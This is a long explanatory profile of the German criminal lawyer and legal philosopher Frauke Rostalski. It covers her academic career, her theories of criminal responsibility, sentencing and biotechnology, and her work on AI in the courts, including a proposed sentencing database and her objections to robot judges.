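# Frauke Rostalski: criminal lawyer, legal philosopher and member of the German Ethics Council

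## Legal training, two doctorates and the Cologne chair

Frauke Rostalski is a German legal scholar who holds the chair of criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and comparative law at the University of Cologne. Since 2020 she has also sat on the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises the German government, parliament and public on ethical questions, above all in the life sciences. Readers interested in AI and law are likely to come across her in debates about whether software should help judges reach decisions and about AI certification, which means testing an AI application against published criteria and confirming the result to users. According to *Prof. Dr. Dr. Frauke Rostalski*, a profile from the university's data science centre, her research ranges from the fundamental principles of criminal law to the effects of digital technology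 on law and society.

Rostalski's first titles on AI date from 2019, seven years after her first book, according to the University of Cologne's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2023), which lists her publications up to September of that year. By then she had trained as a criminal lawyer, with a sideline in medical law and a second degree in philosophy. Most of the steps on that path have their own German names, and some of the steps have no real counterpart elsewhere.

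### State examinations and the first doctorate

A German lawyer qualifies by passing two state examinations. The first comes after university study and covers civil, criminal and public law. Candidates then complete two years of paid practical training in courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and a law firm before taking the second. Those who pass both may become judges, public prosecutors or practising attorneys. This route does not require a doctorate, but lawyers who want a university career need one, and many others take one for the title.

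Rostalski studied law at the Philipps University of Marburg from October 2004 and finished with the first examination in February 2009, according to the University of Cologne's curriculum vitae of September 2021. From October 2006 she also worked towards an additional qualification in medical and pharmaceutical law, and later won the Dieter Meurer Prize as its best graduate. In February and March 2009 she was a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg. In 2017 Marburg licensed her to teach medical law, among other subjects. In 2023 she and Michael Tsambikakis edited a commentary on medical criminal law, a reference work that explains statutes section by section for German courts and lawyers. She wrote the part on killing at the victim's own request.

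In April 2009 she became a research assistant (*wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin*) to Georg Freund, who held a chair at Marburg's institute for criminal sciences. This is the usual first step in an academic career in German law. The assistant helps one professor with teaching and research, and writes a thesis in the remaining time. Rostalski and Freund continued to work together for many years after the job ended. The University of Cologne list includes eleven articles they wrote together, the earliest from 2012 and the latest from 2022. The first concerns people who abandon someone in a helpless situation, an offence under section 221 of the German Criminal Code.

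The two also organised an international symposium on criminal liability for dangerous products at Marburg in 2013 and edited its papers, with contributions from China, Germany, Japan, Spain, Taiwan and Turkey. In 2019 they published the third edition of *Strafrecht – Allgemeiner Teil. Personale Straftatlehre* ("Criminal Law, General Part: A Personal Theory of the Offence"), a 556-page textbook that Freund had previously written alone. They also jointly explain the Criminal Code's section on liability for failing to act in the *Münchener Kommentar*, one of the large commentaries on the Code. Freund is probably the best place to start in tracing the origins of Rostalski's view of criminal law, though they have written so much together that it is hard to tell which ideas came from whom.

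Marburg awarded Rostalski a doctorate in law on 13 December 2011. Her thesis, *Gesinnung und Straftat. Besinnung auf ein rechtsstaatliches Strafrecht* ("Inner Attitude and Criminal Offence: Reflections on a Criminal Law under the Rule of Law"), is about whether the state may hold a person's inner attitude against them when it punishes. The Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published it in 2012. From 2010 to 2012 she held a scholarship from the Hanns Seidel Foundation, one of the publicly funded bodies that support gifted students in Germany. She also spent three months in the spring of 2010 as a guest lecturer in Wuhan, Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing.

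She began her practical legal training at the regional court in Marburg in March 2011, before finishing her doctorate, and completed it two years later with the second state examination. For most of 2011 she was a research assistant, a doctoral candidate and a court trainee at the same time. The second examination qualified her to become a judge, which is relevant to her writing about what judges do and whether a machine could do it.

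### Habilitation, Buffalo and a doctorate in philosophy

In German law faculties a doctorate alone seldom leads to a chair. Candidates traditionally go on to the *Habilitation*, which qualifies a scholar for a professorship. It requires a second major thesis, normally longer than the first and on a different subject. Reviewers report on the thesis, and the candidate then lectures to the faculty and answers questions. If the faculty approves, it grants the *Venia legendi*, the formal right to teach named subjects at a university. A faculty with a vacancy in, say, criminal procedure will look for an applicant whose *Venia* includes that subject.

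Rostalski worked on her habilitation from April 2013 to July 2017. The thesis, *Der Tatbegriff im Strafrecht* ("The Concept of the Act in Criminal Law"), is about what counts as a single criminal act. Mohr Siebeck published it in 2019 as a 550-page book. From January 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, paid for her post through its *Eigene Stelle* ("own position") scheme, which gives scholars a salary to pursue their own project at a host university, with no duties to a particular professor.

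This probably explains why two sources differ on her Marburg years. The University of Cologne curriculum vitae lists her post under Freund as ending in January 2014, while the German Ethics Council's member profile, *Frauke Rostalski*, lists her as a research assistant at the same institute until 2017. She seems to have stayed at the institute, with only the source of her salary changing.

From September 2016 to May 2017 she was away from Marburg, doing research at the State University of New York in Buffalo, where she had spoken at a conference in 2015 on motives and attitudes as grounds for harsher punishment of hate crimes. A fellowship from the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the stay. She had also won a grant from the German Academic Exchange Service and the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which she used only for the six months after her return.

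The Buffalo project compared how prosecutors bring criminal charges in the United States and in Germany. A German prosecutor who has enough evidence must in principle bring a charge, although the law lets prosecutors drop many minor cases. An American prosecutor has wide freedom to decide whether to charge someone and with what, and often drops some charges in return for a guilty plea. The comparison probably interested Rostalski because she was writing a book on the criminal act as a legal unit, and in both countries a good deal depends on how much of a person's conduct goes into a single case.

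Rostalski's final habilitation lecture was about illegal car races on public roads, and covered both the law as it stood and the law as it ought to be. The subject was topical because in 2017 Germany made taking part in such races, which had been a regulatory offence, a crime. Marburg granted her the *Venia legendi* on 5 July 2017 for criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy, economic criminal law, medical criminal law and comparative law.

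Four months later, Rostalski received a second doctorate, in philosophy, from the Friedrich Schiller University in Jena. Andrea Esser of the university's Institute of Philosophy supervised the thesis, *Das Natürlichkeitsargument bei biotechnologischen Maßnahmen* ("The Argument from Naturalness in Biotechnological Measures"), which takes up the objection that some interventions in living things are wrong because they are unnatural. Taking a doctorate after a habilitation is unusual, because the habilitation ranks higher and the doctorate adds nothing to a jurist's formal standing. But the second doctorate gave Rostalski a philosophical training that philosophers had examined, which was valuable for someone who meant to teach legal philosophy. It is also why German pages give her title as "Prof. Dr. Dr."

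### The call to Cologne

German universities generally avoid giving a chair to scholars who completed their habilitation in the same faculty, so they have to apply elsewhere. Some wait years for an offer or never get one.

A university that wants to fill a chair first advertises it. A typical example is the University of Cologne's advertisement for a *Professorship in Media Aesthetics with a focus on Music and Intermediality*, with a closing date in April 2026. Applicants write to the dean of the faculty, must meet the conditions in section 36 of the state's Higher Education Act, and can expect to teach nine hours a week in term. An appointment committee (*Berufungskommission*) of professors, junior academic staff and students reads the applications and invites a few applicants to lecture and answer questions. It asks scholars at other universities to compare the best candidates and draws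 up a ranked list, usually of three names. Once the faculty has approved the list, the head of the university issues a "call" (*Ruf*) to one person on it, normally the first.

A call is only an offer. The candidate negotiates salary, staff and budget and may decline the post, in which case the call can go to the next candidate. A candidate becomes a professor only on formal appointment (*Ernennung*), usually as a civil servant for life.

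In 2012, while she was still a court trainee, Rostalski sat on the Marburg committee that looked for a successor to the criminologist Dieter Rössner. In the month she arrived at Cologne, she joined the committee seeking a successor to the constitutional lawyer Otto Depenheuer.

Cologne offered Rostalski a professorship in January 2018, six months after her habilitation, and her appointment followed on 1 August. In July, the law faculty at Augsburg in Bavaria also offered her a professorship, covering criminal law and criminal procedure, including their international aspects, and economic criminal law. She declined it. The Cologne post was graded W3, the top grade on the German pay scale for professors, while the Augsburg post was graded W2. The Augsburg post's title also didn't include legal philosophy. Either difference could explain her choice, as could the timing, since her Cologne appointment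 was only weeks away.

All four subjects in the name of the Cologne chair were already in the Marburg *Venia*. The first, criminal law in the narrow sense, determines which conduct is an offence and when a person has to answer for it. It includes the definitions of murder, theft and fraud, and the general rules on intention, negligence, attempts, omissions and self-defence. Criminal procedure governs a case from the first suspicion to the final judgment, including what the police may do, how a charge comes about, what evidence a court may use and who can appeal. Rostalski's 2015 essay on *Cleve v. Germany*, a decision of the European Court of Human Rights, falls under criminal procedure. It is about how far the presumption of innocence still binds a court that is acquitting someone.

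Nearly every German chair of criminal law covers both of these, so the additional subjects distinguish one chair from another. Legal philosophy concerns what law is and what could justify a state in punishing anybody. Comparative law examines how different legal systems deal with the same problem, sometimes to measure one's own system against a foreign one and sometimes to understand both. The Buffalo project was comparative work, as is a project under the criminal lawyer Kai Ambos that Rostalski joined in 2019, in which German and Anglo-American scholars discuss the core concepts of criminal law.

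In October 2018, two months after the appointment, she became managing director of Cologne's Institute for Criminal Law and Criminal Procedure. Her first AI projects began in 2019, and she joined the Ethics Council in April 2020. As part of her teaching, she entered a student team in the first nationwide moot court in criminal law in 2019, a competition in which students argue an invented case before a bench, and the team won. Cologne hosted the competition in January 2021. The chair's website, which has a page for the 2026 moot court, still carries Rostalski's name, so she has now held the post for eight years.

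### Early work under the name Frauke Timm

Rostalski's first publications appeared under the name Frauke Timm, so a search for "Rostalski" alone can miss them. The German Ethics Council lists her 2012 book on inner attitude under "Timm, F.". The University of Cologne's list includes every title since 2012 but does not show which name each was published under. Duncker & Humblot's author page, *Frauke Rostalski*, still has the old name in its web address. When the papers of the product liability symposium were published in 2015, the editors were named as Freund and Rostalski. It is safest to search both names for anything from 2012 to 2014, and for discussions of the first book, since reviewers were still writing about it in 2015 and would have had a copy with "Timm" on the cover.

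## What a person may be blamed for: the books on criminal law and philosophy

Most of what Rostalski has written on criminal law follows from the idea that the state may punish people only for breaking a rule they were able to follow. Applied strictly, this idea would stop courts from considering motives in sentencing, change what they may try, and rule out punishing companies.

### Punishing an attitude

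Section 46 of the German Criminal Code lists what a judge should weigh when fixing a sentence. The list includes the offender's motives and aims, and the *Gesinnung*, the inner attitude or cast of mind, that the offence reveals. In *Gesinnung und Straftat* (2012), her law thesis, Rostalski argued that attitudes should carry no weight in criminal law. She took the argument up again in her habilitation thesis, and it runs roughly like this:

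1. In a free state the law may tell people how to behave towards others. It may not tell them what to think.
2. An offence is therefore a breach of a rule of conduct, and punishment is the state's response to that breach.
3. The severity of the punishment should match the gravity of the breach.
4. A bad attitude breaks no rule by itself, and it does not make the breach it accompanies any graver.
5. So a judge who adds months for the attitude is punishing something the law had no right to regulate.

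Few German lawyers would dispute the first step, since they associate punishment for attitudes with dictatorships. The fourth is harder to defend, because intention is also in the mind and nobody proposes to ignore it. Rostalski answers that intention is part of the conduct, because a person who strikes knowing that the blow will injure someone breaks the rule against injuring people more seriously than a careless person does. She thinks the court should not consider why the attacker wanted to injure anyone. In *Der Tatbegriff im Strafrecht* (2019), she made clear that she would exclude aims and motives from the question of guilt as well as from sentencing. That would presumably affect the German definition of murder, which depends partly on motives such as greed.

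Hate crimes are a hard case for this view. Suppose two men each break a stranger's jaw, one in a quarrel over a parking space and the other because the stranger is Black. On Rostalski's view, both should get the same sentence, other things being equal, though many people feel that the second man deserves a harsher one. If he also shouts racist abuse, he can be punished for the insult, because that is something he did. She accepts that attitudes can legitimately be considered in police law, where the aim is to prevent future harm and not to blame anyone.

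Parliament was considering the question. The *Entwurf eines … Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuchs* (2012), a bill from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, described the number of such attacks as alarmingly high and proposed that the sentencing rules name motives showing contempt for human beings. Rostalski responded to the bill in a 2014 article on motives and attitudes as grounds for harsher punishment.

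The Deutscher Richterbund (2012), an association of judges and prosecutors, disagreed on the principle and held that a racist attitude increases guilt. It saw no pressing need for the change, because courts could already take such motives into account, but it welcomed an express mention of them. It said the practical difficulty was proof, since a court has to establish the attitude in each case and give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. This is a problem for supporters of higher sentences, because people often act from several motives at once, and a court that has to separate prejudice from drink and anger may end up examining the defendant's opinions and friends.

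In a 2014 motion by the Greens in the Bundestag, *Hasskriminalität wirkungsvoll statt symbolisch verfolgen* ("Prosecuting Hate Crime Effectively Instead of Symbolically"), Beck, Amtsberg and colleagues defined hate crime by how offenders choose their victims. This suggests a better objection to Rostalski, because choosing a victim is something a person does. But a burglar who picks elderly people because they are easy to rob also chooses victims by group. To distinguish his crime from a hate crime, a court must ask why the offender chose those victims, which means considering his attitude after all.

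A defender of higher sentences could point instead to the fear a racist attack causes among other people who share the victim's background. Rostalski counts only those consequences that the broken rule exists to prevent. The ban on assault protects the person who is hit, so other people's fear would probably not qualify. Her theory looks too narrow here, since that fear is real, foreseeable and caused by the attack.

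Katrin Gierhake responded to the thesis in a 2015 review essay in the online journal *ZIS*, the only full-length essay among the four reviews listed by the University of Cologne. The two seem to have held similar views on policy. When the justice ministry drafted a law to carry out the recommendations of the parliamentary inquiry into the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that had murdered ten people, Rostalski sent the ministry a statement. Gierhake and seven other criminal lawyers, including Freund, endorsed the statement in principle.

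Parliament, by contrast, amended section 46 in 2015 to expressly name racist, xenophobic and other motives showing contempt for human beings, and has since lengthened the list. In 2020, Oliver Harry Gerson argued in the criminal policy journal KriPoZ against adding antisemitic motives, but parliament added them the following year.

### Two kinds of rule

Section 212 of the German Criminal Code sets a prison sentence of at least five years for anyone who kills a person, but it doesn't forbid killing. Karl Binding, a German criminal lawyer who died in 1920, pointed out that a killer meets the conditions of such a section rather than breaking it. The killer breaks a separate rule against killing, which the Code presupposes. Rostalski has written a chapter on Binding's influence.

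Rostalski and Freund base their theory of criminal law on the distinction between conduct norms and sanction norms, and they set it out for students in their 2019 textbook. A *conduct norm* requires or forbids a particular person to do something in a particular situation. A *sanction norm* governs how the state responds when someone has broken a conduct norm. Each needs its own justification. A conduct norm restricts somebody's freedom, so it must serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting another person's body or property, and restrict no more than that purpose warrants. It must also make sense from the position of the person it addresses, given only what that person could know at the time. The question of punishment arises only when someone has broken a justified conduct norm, and some breaches are too slight to be punished.

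The distinction affects how Rostalski reads Article 103 of the German constitution, which requires criminal statutes to be definite. The usual explanation is that citizens need to know in advance what they may not do. She rejects this because, in her view, sanction norms are not addressed to citizens. She holds that the requirement exists so that the state communicates precisely enough with the offender when it punishes.

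German courts sometimes convict a person of one offence or another without deciding which. For example, if the police find a man with stolen jewellery, and he certainly either stole it or knowingly received it from the thief, a court may convict him of "theft or handling stolen goods". Rostalski and Freund concluded in 2015 that this is unconstitutional, because the verdict is the central part of punishment and this one does not specify what he did wrong. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the practice in 2019. The practice has an obvious advantage, since without it a man who is certainly guilty of one of the two offences might go free.

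#### Negligence and blame

In a 2016 article in *Goltdammer's Archiv für Strafrecht*, a leading criminal law journal, Rostalski treated negligence as the basic form of offence and intention as an addition to it. Textbooks usually begin with intentional offences and deal with negligence later as a special case. She argued that anyone who breaks a conduct norm is at least negligent, because they could have recognised that their behaviour was likely to harm someone, and could and should have avoided it. A driver who sees a cyclist and reverses over them anyway breaks the same rule against endangering others as a driver who reverses without looking, but more gravely. On this view every intentional offence contains a negligent one, so a court that cannot prove intention may still convict of negligence wherever the law punishes it.

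Her most controversial claim is that there is no wrongful conduct without blame. German criminal lawyers traditionally ask, in order, whether the conduct fits the definition of an offence, whether it was unlawful, and whether the person was to blame. Under this scheme, someone who attacks a passer-by during a psychotic episode has acted unlawfully but is not to blame. Rostalski thinks this makes no sense, because conduct norms are addressed to particular people, and someone who was unable to understand or follow the norm at that moment had no norm to break.

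The wording of the Criminal Code conflicts with her view. It allows self-defence against an *unlawful* attack, and it lets a court send a person who was not to blame to a psychiatric hospital for an *unlawful* act. If the psychotic attacker has done nothing unlawful, the passer-by would seem to have no right to hit back. Rostalski discusses both problems, along with the position of people who help someone else commit an offence. She treats confinement in a hospital as a way of averting danger, like police law. The same reasoning could extend to the passer-by, who needs a right to stop a danger whether or not anyone is to blame for it. This is coherent, but it requires reading "unlawful" in one sense for punishment and another for self-defence, which the traditional scheme avoids.

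The same idea leads her to reject criminal penalties for companies. Blame requires someone who can understand a rule and be guided by it. She does not think a company can do this, though its managers can. In 2020, when the German government planned sanctions against companies, she published an article calling the plan legislation gone astray.

Her disputes over norm theory are often with people who accept its basic distinction. In 2022 she and Freund published an article in *Goltdammer's Archiv* on how to get from the text of a criminal statute to a sanction norm. Urs Kindhäuser and Joachim Renzikowski, both well known for their own work on norms, commented on it. Freund and Rostalski replied in the same volume with "Lost in translation?", a title that suggests they thought their critics had misunderstood them. That year Rostalski, Renzikowski and Alexander Aichele also edited a collection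 that presents norm theory as the basis for a universal doctrine of criminal law.

### What counts as one act

The German word *Tat*, "act" or "offence", has different meanings at different stages of a criminal case. When lawyers ask whether someone is guilty, it means the offence as the Code defines it. In a trial its meaning is much looser, and according to the Federal Court of Justice it covers all the defendant's conduct that, on an ordinary view of life, forms a single event with the incident in the charge. The parts must be so closely connected that trying them separately would seem unnatural.

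Rostalski compares the result to a sea of lonely islands, each with its own laws. She argues for a single concept on the grounds that punishment is a response to an offence, and that substantive criminal law, the trial and sentencing all serve to make that response legitimate. All three must therefore be concerned with the same thing, which is the breach of a particular conduct norm, together with any harm the norm was meant to prevent.

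She also has a deeper objection to the court's definition. Around 1900 the criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt, impressed by the natural sciences, tried to classify crimes much as a botanist classifies plants, starting from human actions as they appear in the world. Rostalski replies that offences do not exist independently of a community's rules. Only the rules a community makes can determine which stretch of behaviour counts as a single wrong, so nobody can decide this by looking at an event and asking whether it feels like a unit.

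In a hypothetical case, the police find an unlicensed pistol in a man's car in March, and a court fines him for illegal possession. In September a laboratory matches the pistol to a robbery he committed in February. Article 103 of the constitution forbids punishing anyone twice for the same act, so whether the state may try him for the robbery depends on whether the possession and the robbery count as the same act.

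Under the court's definition, one can argue that the answer is no. Illegal possession is a continuing offence, so the man was committing it in February, when he pointed the pistol at a cashier, and was still committing it when the police stopped him. Because the possession and the robbery overlapped, one could call them a single event, and the fine would then have disposed of the robbery too. This would also put the first judge in an odd position, because a German criminal court must examine the whole act before it, and the judge would have had to investigate a robbery that nobody had charged or even knew about.

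German courts have generally avoided this outcome in cases involving weapons, for example by treating the decision to commit the serious crime as a break in the continuing offence. Most people would approve, but the definition gives little guidance on when such a break occurs. Rostalski reviews decades of case law on continuing offences and criminal organisations to argue that the results are arbitrary.

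The pistol case is easy on Rostalski's own account, because the man broke two conduct norms, one against keeping a gun without a licence and another against taking property by force. He therefore committed two acts, and a second trial for the robbery does not punish him again for the possession. The judge in March had only to decide whether the charge of illegal possession was correct. Rostalski considers this restriction very important, because a judge who looks for further offences takes over part of the prosecutor's role and acquires an interest in the result. She regards this as a relic of the old inquisitorial trial, in which one official both investigated and judged.

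Smaller acts could mean more trials, because a prosecutor could divide a night's events into five charges and bring them one after another until a court convicts. Rostalski turned to American law, where double jeopardy has long depended on legal definitions. Under the test in *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), two offences are different if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. This test gives little protection against repeated trials, and the Supreme Court had to add to it. In *Ashe v. Swenson* (1970), masked men had robbed six poker players. A jury acquitted Ashe of robbing one of them, and the prosecutor then tried him for robbing another. The Supreme Court held that the first jury had decided that Ashe was not one of the robbers, so the state could not have a second jury decide the same question.

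Rostalski proposes proportionality as the standard for repeated trials. Because a trial is itself a serious intrusion on a person's freedom, the state may impose another only if enough is at stake. She would also make it easier for prosecutors to add charges during a trial, so that fewer cases need a second one. These proposals address much of the worry, but they somewhat weaken her case against the Federal Court of Justice, because proportionality is also a matter of judgement. A defendant in her system would know more exactly what the first trial had covered, but still could not be certain whether there would be another.

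The book also covers less familiar cases of the problem. In Europe, for instance, a person tried in one country may face charges over the same events in another, and Rostalski wants a single legal concept of the act to apply across borders. Wolfgang Wohlers reviewed the book in 2022 in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*.

### Is it wrong because it is unnatural?

Rostalski's philosophy thesis applies the same theory of conduct norms to cloning and genetic intervention. If every legal prohibition restricts someone's freedom, each one needs a justification, and people often argue that a procedure should be banned because it is unnatural. In *Das Natürlichkeitsargument bei biotechnologischen Maßnahmen*, Rostalski (2019) asked whether that argument can ever justify a legal prohibition, leaving private morality aside.

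The first difficulty is defining "natural". According to the publisher's summary of *Das Natürlichkeitsargument bei biotechnologischen Maßnahmen*, the debate generally relies on Aristotle's separation of nature and art. For Aristotle, a natural thing such as a tree has the source of its movement and rest within itself, while a bed gets its form from a carpenter. Rostalski argues that this distinction cannot be maintained for human nature. Her conclusion is understandable because vaccination, schooling and spectacles have all changed what people can do, and it is hard to separate what is natural in a person from what is not.

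She then distinguishes two kinds of argument that often look alike. Some people hold that what is natural deserves protection for its own sake, perhaps as part of humanity's heritage or because Christian teaching places the human body beyond our control. Others mention nature but are really concerned about something else, such as safety or human dignity.

Reproductive cloning is her main example. In her view, someone who objects only that cloning is unnatural is using a supposedly unbeatable argument to end the discussion. Neither the feeling that nature is good nor the fact that nature usually works in a certain way justifies a law. The claim that cloning would violate the clone's dignity, however, is a reason that a lawyer can examine. Rostalski considers dignity separately for the clone, the person cloned, others involved and the human species. This argument has to succeed without relying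 on cloning being unnatural. She concludes that appeals to naturalness obstruct the debate.

Rostalski rejects bans that protect competent adults from their own choices, but thinks that protecting other people's self-determination can justify a ban. Doping in sport, which she wrote about in 2012, may be an example. If most competitors take a drug, those who would rather not are under pressure to take it too.

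The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises the most interesting objection. He fears that people whose parents selected their genes could not regard themselves as the equals of those who had designed them. Rostalski classifies this as an argument about autonomy and rejects it as a defence of the natural. Yet the argument may still depend partly on nature. Parents also shape a child through upbringing, but the child can later resist that. Habermas values an ordinary genetic inheritance because no other person chose it, and "natural" is a fairly good word for that.

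### Punishment as resonance

"Strafe als Resonanz. Zum legitimen Zweck von Strafrecht und Strafe" ("Punishment as Resonance: On the Legitimate Purpose of Criminal Law and Punishment"), which Rostalski published in *Goltdammer's Archiv* in 2024, returns to the question underlying all her work on criminal law. The image of resonance fits the theory she set out in 2019, in which an offence and its punishment form a kind of exchange. By breaking a conduct norm, the offender in effect denies that it applies. With its verdict, the state contradicts the offender and confirms that the norm still holds.

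In the 2019 book, Rostalski rejected the common view that preventing crime justifies punishment. Locking up a thief to deter others uses the thief as a means to their good behaviour, which she considers incompatible with human dignity. Prevention also concerns what a person might do in future, so it fits badly with a criminal law that is supposed to respond to an act already committed.

If punishment is a reply, though, it is not obvious why a court should send anyone to prison rather than simply announce that the defendant did wrong. Rostalski accepts that the verdict is itself part of the punishment and holds that whether more is needed depends on how serious the breach was. A verdict alone would hardly seem an adequate response to murder. German law allows one in rare cases, such as when a father's careless driving causes a crash that kills his own child. The court can then find him guilty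 and impose no penalty, which fits her theory well. It is much harder to derive from the theory whether a robbery calls for three years or six. Comparing how serious breaches are can rank offences, but it does not determine how severe punishments should be overall.

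## How AI entered the work: courts, certification and responsibility

One of Rostalski's first publications on AI, in 2019, proposed a database showing what sentences other courts had imposed in similar cases. Her theory of punishment leaves open how long a sentence should be, and the proposal offered a partial answer. That year she also wrote about responsibility for AI and about the prospect of a state that punishes every crime.

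In September 2018, a month after she took up the Cologne chair, she joined a working group on responsibility and machine learning at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, one of her first roles in the field. She also took on a role at the journal *REthinking Law*, which published her article "Verantwortung und KI" ("Responsibility and AI") the following year. According to the University of Cologne, she is a founding member and spokesperson of its research centre for the law and ethics of digital transformation. She is also a scientific director of the Legal Tech Lab Cologne. "Legal tech" is software that does part of a lawyer's work.

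PREVENT, one of her digital projects outside the courts, dealt with disinformation campaigns and with public authorities' use of social bots, which are automated accounts on social media. A bot can answer a false rumour within seconds, and do so thousands of times. But unless the authority labels the account, the state is hiding its part in public debate, which is close to what it accuses those spreading disinformation of doing. The Universität zu Köln website now lists PREVENT among the chair's completed projects, along with the sentencing database and KITQAR, a project on quality standards for AI training data.

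### Smart Sentencing

People who commit equally serious thefts in Germany may get different sentences depending on where they are tried. In *Smart Sentencing* (2019), Rostalski and Malte Völkening, then a research assistant at her chair, cite studies that found considerable differences between regions, mainly between north and south, and much smaller ones within a single court district. A theory that ties punishment to the gravity of the breach cannot justify these differences, because a theft is no graver in one city than in another.

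In 1961 the criminal lawyer Eduard Dreher observed that judges measure each new case against a typical earlier one, their secret yardstick. Some courts have turned these comparisons into internal sentencing tables for common offences, known as *Haustarife* ("house tariffs"). Rostalski and Völkening have some sympathy for the judges and see the tables as an attempt to treat like cases alike, as far as a judge knows of them. A judge in Hamburg cannot easily find out what a court in Munich imposes for a 50-euro theft, because the usual legal databases hold relatively few judgments from trial courts.

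Several German scholars wanted to borrow sentencing guidelines from the United States, where a commission's tables turn the circumstances of the offence and the offender's record into a fairly precise sentence. Since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, American judges have been free to depart from the guidelines, but they must address them in their reasons. Rostalski and Völkening objected that a judge who wants to avoid the extra work will follow the table. Tables also give more weight to whatever is easy to count, such as the value of stolen goods, than to things that may matter more in the individual case.

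Their alternative was a national database that software would compile automatically:

1. The courts' judgments go into the system.
2. The software looks for the reasons behind each sentence. German judgments usually collect these in a section of their own and use stock phrases, such as "in the defendant's favour", so a language-processing program can find them even when the wording varies.
3. It stores these reasons together with the sentence the court imposed.
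4. A judge with a new case enters its main features, for example the value of the goods, a confession and any relevant previous convictions. The system shows the range of sentences in comparable cases. With enough data, it can also estimate how much each feature adds or takes away.
5. The judge reads the anonymised judgments behind the figures and adjusts the sentence for whatever is special about the new case.

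The fourth step is the most ambitious. Suppose two thieves each take goods worth 50 euros, one after careful planning and the other because nobody was looking. The judge in the second case cannot simply copy the sentence from the first. But if the database holds thousands of thefts, statistical methods can separate how the value of the goods affected the sentence from how the planning did, so cases that match only in part are useful too.

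The proposal also fills the gap in Rostalski's theory. She and Völkening hold that the weight of a wrong depends partly on the values of the society where it happens, as far as the law can accept them. On this view, the sentences that courts across the country usually impose are evidence of what people regard as appropriate.

The figures are not very direct evidence, because they show what judges do, and judges may all be too harsh or too lenient. Rostalski and Völkening reply that the figures are only an aid, which each judge must use critically, and that the typical case can change as values change, for instance if an insult comes to seem more or less serious. This is reasonable, but they also note that German appeal courts treat an unusually high sentence as a legal error if the judge hasn't specially justified it. Once everyone can look up what is usual, departing from it will take more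 courage and more work, which is much the same objection they raise against the American guidelines.

A sentencing database is also in some tension with Rostalski's first book. She thinks judges should not add months to a sentence for an offender's bad motives. Past sentences include those months, and a database would carry them into new sentences, though statistical analysis might at least show how many there are.

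#### Copying old mistakes

A system that learns from past judgments can repeat their prejudices. Earlier research had found that the reasons judges write down do not always explain the sentence. Some of these reasons had no measurable effect, and some supposedly mitigating ones were associated with higher sentences. Rostalski and Völkening answered that a large database would reveal such oddities.

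That works for reasons stated in the judgment. A judge who punishes foreign defendants more severely is unlikely to write this down, and anonymisation, which removes names and other identifying details, may delete the only clue. In the database, the extra months would then look like ordinary variation or like the effect of some other feature those defendants share. Checking for this would require information about defendants that the published judgments leave out.

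Many judgments are also incomplete. Courts need to state only the decisive reasons, and the law sometimes allows a shortened judgment that gives no reasons for the sentence.

Rostalski and Völkening thought the main technical difficulty was that software could not really understand a text. They expected it to struggle for the foreseeable future with ideas such as the "criminal energy" behind an offence. Language models have since removed most of this obstacle, as they can read a judgment and classify such passages. Rostalski now says the biggest challenge for AI in the courts is the poor quality of training data, which risks unjustified discrimination. She adds that too few judgments exist in digital form.

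### Why software should not replace the judge

Smart Sentencing leaves the decision to a person. Rostalski's 2020 essay "Iudex ex machina?" ("A Judge from the Machine?") is about the use of new technology in finding the law. She later discussed robot judges in *Artificial Intelligence in the legal system*, an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts whose working group on law and ethics she heads. There she distinguishes systems that support a decision, including the sentencing database, from systems that make it, and rejects the latter for serious cases.

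Her first reason is that Article 101 of the constitution guarantees everyone their lawful judge, which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean a human being. That is a strong argument in a German court today, but it doesn't explain why the rule is a good one, and parliament could change the rule.

The second, more fundamental reason starts from the fact that any conviction may be wrong, however carefully the court has examined the evidence. Society accepts this risk once the evidence meets the legal standard. Rostalski thinks society can do so only because the person who decides is an equal member of it, and she thinks nobody should have to bear the same risk when a machine decides.

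Suppose, though, that human judges wrongly convict three defendants in every thousand and a program only one. Keeping the human judges would then mean two more innocent people in prison, and it would be hard to persuade them that being judged by an equal was worth it. Rostalski's theory of punishment suggests the reply that if a verdict is a community's answer to someone who has broken its rules, only a member of the community can give it. This is a good reason for a human to pronounce the verdict, but a weaker reason to ignore a program that is better at spotting a false confession. Rostalski does accept AI as an aid in analysing evidence.

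She limits her objection to important decisions, above all in criminal law. This leaves room for automation in minor disputes, such as claims for compensation after a delayed flight.

Even software that only assists judges can threaten their independence, which Article 97 protects. Rostalski argues that courts which buy their systems from private companies will come to depend on those companies. She would prefer the state to develop its own, but notes that the money normally comes from the executive, which the courts are supposed to check. No judge should have to use such a system or adopt its proposals, and the system must explain them.

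These safeguards may not be enough for a judge with too many files. According to Deutscher Richterbund figures cited in the interview's introduction, open criminal proceedings rose by almost 30 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Rostalski hopes AI will relieve the courts, but the more pressure judges are under, the more tempting it becomes to simply accept the suggested sentence. In 2019 she and Völkening presented the database mainly as a remedy for unequal sentences. If it is used mainly to save time, the fifth step, in which the judge reads the earlier judgments, will probably be the first that judges skip.

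#### If the state could punish everything

In 2019 Rostalski also published "Brave New World. Vom (Alp-)Traum lückenloser Straftatenahndung in Zeiten der Digitalisierung" ("Brave New World: On the Dream, or Nightmare, of Punishing Every Offence in the Digital Age") in *Goltdammer's Archiv*. Punishing every offence has an understandable appeal, because whether the police catch a shoplifter is at present partly luck, and that seems unfair to the ones they catch.

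To catch every offender, however, the state would have to watch everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz raised another problem in 1968, arguing that rules depend on some ignorance, because people would respect them less if they knew how often others broke them. Because German prosecutors generally have to bring charges, a machine that found every petty fraud could also lead to an enormous number of trials.

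### Certification

Most people who use an AI system cannot tell whether it is any good. Certification is meant to help them, and Rostalski has called herself a great supporter of it. She leads a project to develop a certification standard. The expert platform KI.NRW started the project in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and the Federal Office for Information Security is a partner in it. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI near Bonn, runs the platform.

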